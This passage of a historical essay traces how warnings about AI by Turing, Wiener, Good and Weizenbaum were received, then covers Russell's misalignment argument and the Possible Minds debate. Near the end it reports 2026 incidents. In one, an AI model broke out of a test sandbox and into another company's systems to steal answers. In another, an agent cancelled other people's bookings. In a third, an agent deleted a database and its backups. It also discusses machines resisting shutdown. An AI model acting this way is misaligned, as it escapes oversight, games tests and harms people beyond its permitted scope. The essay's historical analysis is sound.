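McCarthy also objected on the merits. He thought using a computer as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" some mental disorders, and that the harm to the patient matters. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as an object. The two men disagreed about what counts as a cure, and their reputations could not settle that question.

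McCarthy seems to have misread Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers could not reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied that he had written that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He had argued that a computer would always be alien to some human concerns because it would learn from different experiences.

### Two other reviewers at Stanford

Two of McCarthy's colleagues at Stanford were more patient with the book. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had worked with artificial intelligence researchers, found it a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he agreed that people should not trust a complex program merely because they had trusted its original design. As the program grows, he wrote, it becomes an experiment that only experience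 can validate. But he did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which inventions were too dangerous. Machines that understood speech, for example, might make mass wiretapping irresistible but might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words.

Lederberg thought Weizenbaum's technical reputation would make his slogans against technology more persuasive. According to Loeb, Weizenbaum's friend Lewis Mumford, a well-known critic of technology, had convinced him that it sometimes matters when a member of the scientific establishment says what humanists have long been saying.

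The reviewers also treated Weizenbaum differently in private. In the version of his review that he sent to McCarthy in March 1976, Lederberg wrote that people who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices" that may result. Lederberg later said he had changed a sentence after Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a teenager, pointed out an unintended meaning, and it was probably this one. In September 1976, when Stanford was preparing to issue the reviews together and had invited Weizenbaum to comment, he complained that McCarthy would not change his review.

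The third review, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976), was by Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist who worked on artificial intelligence. He reduced the book to a short argument: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience cannot be put into language, so it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs. He replied that the first premise is hard to apply, since people sometimes want to be anonymous, as when they vote. He thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions.

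Buchanan then compared Weizenbaum unfavorably with Wiener, who he said had raised the same concerns in less inflammatory books. He also found Wiener's solution in *God and Golem, Inc.* much more constructive. Wiener had proposed to "render unto man the things which are man's" and leave the computer its own share of the work. Twelve years after Wiener's death, a researcher in the field thus treated him as a more reasonable critic than Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT.

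Buchanan preferred *God and Golem* because Weizenbaum had attacked colleagues by name and asked them to give up some of their research, whereas computer specialists could accept *God and Golem* and go on working. Buchanan did not mention that Wiener, in his letter about guided missiles, had also refused certain work.

### What happened to Weizenbaum

According to Loeb, many colleagues thanked Weizenbaum for the book and told him they shared his concerns but had not said so publicly. This account comes from Weizenbaum's own letter to Mumford, so he may have exaggerated the support, but it is a reminder that public reviews do not record everyone's opinion.

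Weizenbaum kept his professorship and found a large audience. In 1983 he attacked the claims of a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck in The New York Review of Books. When they objected, he replied there that he and Feigenbaum had been friends for more than twenty years, and denied that the review continued an old quarrel. The first British edition of *Computer Power and Human Reason* followed in 1984. It drew a fair amount of media attention, which Wood, in *Idle Worship*, attributed mainly to a new preface attacking computer games.

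The attention did not bring the restraint he had asked for. A 1979 collection on computers reprinted one of his articles and followed it with two replies that disagreed with him, which it did for no other chapter. Loeb describes him as deeply depressed by how little effect the book had had. There is no sign that any leading researcher gave up a project because of it.

But his reputation among other researchers had changed. "I have pronounced heresy, and I am a heretic," he told The New York Times in 1977. He had been an insider when he wrote the book, and writing it helped make him an outsider. The same may be partly true of Wiener, whose colleagues called him an eccentric for talking about the responsibility of scientists. If so, Wiener's poor standing was partly a result of his warnings, not simply a cause of how people received them.

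### Comparing the four cases

| Warning | Author's position | Who answered | Next ten years or so |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Turing, 1951**, radio talk: machines may take control | Leading logician and computer pioneer | No known reply on control | Researchers adopted his method but not his warning |
| **Wiener, 1960**, article in *Science*: fast learning machines may pursue the wrong goal | Famous mathematician outside artificial intelligence | Samuel, in the same journal | National honors, but no known change in research |
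| **Good, 1965**, technical paper: machines may design better machines | Respected statistician with research posts in Britain | No well-known reply | Apparently little attention |
| **Weizenbaum, 1976**, book: computers should not replace human judgment | MIT professor of computer science | McCarthy, Lederberg and Buchanan | Many readers and strained friendships, but no known change in research |

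Unlike Turing and Good, Wiener received a published reply from a leading expert within five months. His fame and publication in *Science* probably helped. But Turing and Good were respected and had no comparable quarrels, and their warnings had no more effect than his. This is strong evidence against the simplest personal explanation, that researchers would have acted on Wiener's warnings if they had come from someone they respected.

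Wiener's standing may still have hurt him, even though the other warnings had similar results. Turing's warning could have failed because he gave it on the radio, Good's because it took up a small part of a paper about the brain, and Weizenbaum's because he insulted the people he wanted to persuade. Wiener had a better place to publish than Turing and a clearer argument than Good, so he might have expected more success than either.

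Four cases are also few, and they are not independent. Turing and Wiener both drew on Butler, Good had worked with Turing, and Wiener influenced Weizenbaum. These warnings are well known today partly because later readers looked for early warnings. A warning that engineers quietly accepted and acted on in the 1960s would be much harder to find.

A better test would be to publish the same argument in the same journal under a different name. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler's warning in *Science* about military computers came close to this, since neither man was nearly as famous as Wiener. The objections in Burck's *Fortune* article concerned Johnson and Kobler's assumptions and lack of evidence, and would have applied to any author.

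## How later readers judged the warnings

Wiener had offended people by snoring through colleagues' lectures and dropping friends without explanation. He died in Stockholm in March 1964. If dislike of him had been the main obstacle to his warnings, they should have gained ground as those people retired. His warning about learning machines did find readers among AI researchers, but it took about fifty years.

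### The quiet decades and the award

Wiener's work remained in print. Pesi Masani, a mathematician who had published with him in the 1950s, edited his collected papers, for which Samuel wrote his 1981 comments. But cybernetics had become a small field, so fewer scientists had a professional reason to read him. A machine-learning paper, *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (2025), quotes a writer who blames supporters of symbolic AI for this decline. According to that writer, they controlled national funding by the mid-1960s and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research".

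The timing is doubtful, because von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois kept its government funding until the early 1970s. Lost funding also explains only why cybernetics shrank, since Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* was still available in libraries.

In 1987 Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility named a prize after Wiener. *Versions of the Tasks Set*, a speech at the first presentation, called MIT an especially fitting place to begin because it had been Wiener's intellectual home for more than forty years. When the security expert Bruce Schneier won the prize, he quoted the group's reasons for it in *Norbert Wiener Award* (2008). The group wanted to honor people who saw the importance of a public educated in science and took a broad view of the social issues of computing.

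The group gave the award until 2013 and later closed. A society of engineers concerned with the social effects of technology then took over the award (IEEE SSIT, *Norbert Wiener Award*). The society presented it to the computer scientist Moshe Vardi at its third "Norbert Wiener in the 21st Century" conference, according to Technology and Society.

The award honored what Wiener said about society and the responsibility of scientists, the side of him that Heims's typical scientist could not take seriously. Someone could have won it while rejecting his argument about learning machines.

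### The biographies

Heims published his double biography in 1980, Masani published a life of Wiener in 1990, and Conway and Siegelman published theirs in 2005. Freeman Dyson compared the three books in The New York Review of Books. He found that Heims focused on politics, Masani on mathematics, and Conway and Siegelman on Wiener's family and friendships. He considered Masani's book the best as scholarship.

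The 2005 book, with its account of the break with McCulloch, brought Wiener back into the newspapers. Publishers Weekly wrote that his legacy was "largely forgotten and misunderstood", according to excerpts collected by the Cybernetics Society. Booklist thought the book timely because information technology was giving security agencies new powers and putting more people out of work. The excerpts are mostly praise, but the collection includes a letter objecting to a review by Clive Thompson, who had called Wiener a "lesser-known scientist" and "smaller than history". The letter writer replied that cybernetics was alive and well.

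These readers were interested in Wiener's life, in surveillance and in jobs. Dyson ended his review by listing which of Wiener's fears had come true, and the list did not include a machine that pursues the wrong goal.

### Russell and the purpose put into the machine

Around 2013, writers on the risks of advanced AI began to quote Wiener's 1960 article. Some had already reached similar conclusions and were struck by how much of their thinking he had anticipated. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, has repeatedly quoted the article's sentence about making sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really desire.

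Russell (2014) also made the point without relying on Wiener. In *Of myths and moonshine*, he began with optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of some quantity. If a system controls many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those others. He compared this to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

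Suppose a factory has 100 hours of labor a week to divide between production, x, and maintenance, y. The owner tells a machine to maximize x, but actually values x times y, because output is worthless if the equipment fails. The best division is 50 hours each, worth 2,500. A weak machine that can move only 10 hours from an even split sets the hours at 60 and 40, worth 2,400, and the owner may never notice the mistake. A machine that can move 40 hours sets them at 90 and 10, worth 900. A machine that controls all the hours sets them at 100 and 0, worth nothing.

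The objective is equally wrong in every case, but it does more damage as the machine gains more control. The damage also depends on production and maintenance competing for the same hours. If they used separate workers, the machine would have no reason to cut maintenance.

Russell explained the long period without disasters in a similar way. In an interview, Russell and Woodson (2020) discussed what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine optimizes an objective that people give it. He said this had been more or less acceptable because the machines had mostly stayed in the laboratory, played games like chess and been "pretty stupid"; a chess program, for example, would never try to bribe the referee.

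In a set of slides, Russell paired Wiener's sentence with King Midas under the label "value misalignment". Wiener had written that people might be unable to interfere with a machine because its action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to stop it in time. Russell cut this reason and gave a different one, that a machine is more likely to achieve its main goal, whatever it is, if it stays in operation and acquires more resources.

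Slowing Wiener's machine down would make it safer, but Russell's machine might stop people from switching it off. Samuel had objected that machines have no will of their own. Russell's machine would not need one, because staying on would serve the goal people had given it. However, it would have to understand that someone might switch it off, so Russell's argument requires a more capable machine than Wiener's did.

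Russell discussed Wiener at greater length in his 2019 essay *The Purpose Put into the Machine*. He recognized that in 1950 Wiener had worried mainly about human elites using machines against everyone else. But he considered the problem described in the 1960 sentence the source of the existential risk from superintelligent AI, the danger that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. He also overstated the success of Samuel's program when he wrote that it had learned to play checkers "far better than its creator", since Wiener reported that Samuel caught up after some practice.

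### The disagreement in Possible Minds

Russell wrote that essay for *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of twenty-five essays, edited by John Brockman, that took *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its starting point. The contributors disagreed about Wiener. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the world had become more complex than Wiener foresaw and feared it was worse than anything Wiener had imagined. The historian David Kaiser found many of the central arguments in Wiener's book closer to the nineteenth century than the twenty-first, and thought Wiener had never fully accepted Shannon's idea of information without meaning.

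In *Possible Minds*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd (2019) called Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". In his adaptation for Slate, *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, he credited Wiener with seeing that organisms, brains and societies depend on flows of information. But he considered cybernetics an almost complete failure outside engineering. He also thought Wiener's emphasis on control had kept him from imagining a world in which innovation came from below.

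Lloyd concluded from Wiener's bad forecasts that people should be skeptical of predictions of superintelligence. That does not quite follow, because one of Wiener's largest mistakes was to underestimate how powerful computers would become. Wiener's errors are a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker admired Wiener for explaining purpose through feedback and for defending an open society. He thought this defense conflicted with Wiener's fear of runaway technology, since a society with good feedback can notice harm and correct it. He wrote that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century because engineers and governments learned from the accidents.

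Pinker called the stories about wrong goals "self-refuting". In his view, they depend on people being clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also depend on a machine that could rewire human brains but would misunderstand a simple request. He argued that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

His point about the machine conflicts with his own statement a few pages earlier that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a machine could understand exactly what its owner meant and still pursue the goal it was built with. His point about people is stronger, because engineers do test their machines. But accident statistics help only if people survive the early accidents and can change the machine before the next one. People could do that with cars, but Wiener feared they could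 not with a computer that helped decide when to launch a nuclear attack.

Pinker admired much of Wiener's work and had no quarrel with him, but objected to his warnings on their merits. He called Wiener a tech prophet, partly as a criticism, but gave reasons that would apply to any author. He also argued, much as Samuel had in 1960, that people confuse intelligence with a desire for power.

### What readers of 2025 and 2026 take from him

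*Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses agency problems, the difficulties that arise when one party acts for another, in AI systems that act on people's behalf. It begins this discussion with Wiener's 1960 sentence, including the clause about speed that Russell's slides omit, and also cites Samuel's refutation. It argues that these problems are likely to get worse as agents work with less supervision and become better at reaching goals that are easy to measure but incomplete.

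*The history of digital ethics* (2025) credits Wiener with warning about AI before it had a name, and traces his critical view of technology to the atomic bomb. It discusses him under the heading of control, together with the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who asked in 1968 how people could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers". This concern is closer to Wiener's 1950 warning about a governing machine than to his 1960 warning about machines that take instructions literally.

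AI researchers often cite Wiener as a forerunner. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces machine intelligence to cybernetics and presents McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 paper as inspired by Wiener's program. This gives him too much credit, because Pitts did not start working with him until the autumn of 1943.

*Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* discusses Wiener's technical work rather than his warnings. According to the paper, ideas from applied cybernetics have returned to the mainstream of applied AI after six decades, and theorists are again studying stability and feedback. Its historical account gives the wrong dates for the Macy conferences.

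*How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) connects today's language models, which generate text by prediction, with Wiener's wartime work on predicting the paths of aircraft. It argues that after the war he tried to turn public attention to civilian uses of this research, and notes that his preface to a 1964 reprint does not mention missiles. The omission is weak evidence that he was hiding the military work, because he had described the anti-aircraft project openly in *Cybernetics*. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, that it helped its inventors attract funding and keep their distance from Wiener, and that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies.

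General readers still know Wiener mainly for predicting that machines would cause unemployment. In August 2026, TechRadar made his comparison of automatic machines with slave labor its quote of the day. *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented the comparison as foreshadowing the displacement of human workers.

### What he got wrong

Wiener's clearest failure was his timetable for unemployment, since the crisis he had told Reuther to expect had not arrived by 1969. Pessimists Archive, in the essay reprinted by Freethink, concludes that his prophecies did not come true. Dyson was kinder in 2005, writing that machines were displacing millions of skilled workers, who were sinking into poverty. But he gave no figures, and he mentioned in the same review that American companies were moving work to India, which also put people out of work.

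Dyson thought that Wiener's "nightmare vision of a few giant computers" controlling society had failed because microprocessors put computers in private hands. Nobody in the 1940s had foreseen these small, cheap chips. But the vision was as much Dubarle's as Wiener's. Lloyd faults Wiener for expecting computers to stay expensive, but Wiener had foreseen small, fairly cheap ones. He mistakenly pictured them in factories rather than in people's homes.

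Wiener was too optimistic about artificial limbs. Lloyd notes that in 1950 Wiener thought limbs connected to the wearer's nerves were close, but almost seventy years later they were still at a very early stage. He underestimated chess computers. In 1948 he described a machine that would look two or three moves ahead, and in 1997 a computer beat the world champion.

### Three cases from 2026

Wiener had no accidents to show his readers in 1960. In September 2026, Bruce Schneier, who had won the Wiener Award, and Barath Raghavan described three accidents in *AIs as Modern Genies*. In each, an AI completed its task in a way that went against its controllers' intentions.

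In July, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test inside an isolated computer environment. The model broke out onto the open internet and into another company's systems to steal the answers. In a case reported in August, a person wanted a place in a full gym class, and an AI agent found out how to cancel other people's reservations. Both systems reached the stated goal by a method nobody had meant to allow, as Wiener's first and fourth premises predict. In April, an agent ran into a problem during a routine job and deleted a company's database and all its backups. That looks more like a blunder than a goal achieved too literally, but it is the best example of Wiener's point that an action can be fast and irrevocable.

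The July case also bears on Pinker's argument. OpenAI was testing the model before release, as Pinker expected sensible people to do, but the test itself caused the trouble. His claim that AI could handle only narrow, well-defined problems was reasonable in 2019 but does not describe these systems. But none of the three cases resembles the war Wiener feared, and in each one people found out what had happened and could respond, which is the kind of feedback Pinker had in mind.

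### Better readers or better machines?

Some admirers believe that later research proved Wiener right. David Auerbach, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued in 2017 that cyberneticians had "got the philosophy right" while the symbolists seemed to be making more progress. He thought the success of deep learning programs at Go supported Wiener's picture of minds as embodied creatures in an environment. Deep learning trains large artificial neural networks on data, so it supports the cyberneticians' interest in such networks. It supports the rest of their philosophy less clearly, because a Go program has no body and interacts only with a board game. The success of a method also wouldn't show that Wiener's warning about goals was correct.

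The order of events suggests that the machines influenced later readers more than any new understanding of Wiener's text did. Russell reached the central point through optimization theory, and other writers on AI risk found in Wiener an argument they already had. When Woodson asked why AI had become such a common subject, Russell answered that it was "primarily the technology". Those who quoted Wiener did not always read him closely either, since the shortened version of his sentence omits the speed that made his machine dangerous.

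Wiener's bad reputation could have led later readers to overlook his article. McCarthy and Minsky did not consider themselves his followers, and students who learned AI from them may have had little reason to look it up. But Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines also attracted little attention for years, even though Good did not have a similarly bad reputation.

Wiener's reputation probably helps his warnings today, because a writer who quotes a famous MIT mathematician from 1960 can show that the concern is older than the current AI industry. Pessimists Archive uses the concern's age to argue against the warnings, pointing out that experts have been raising this alarm for more than sixty years.
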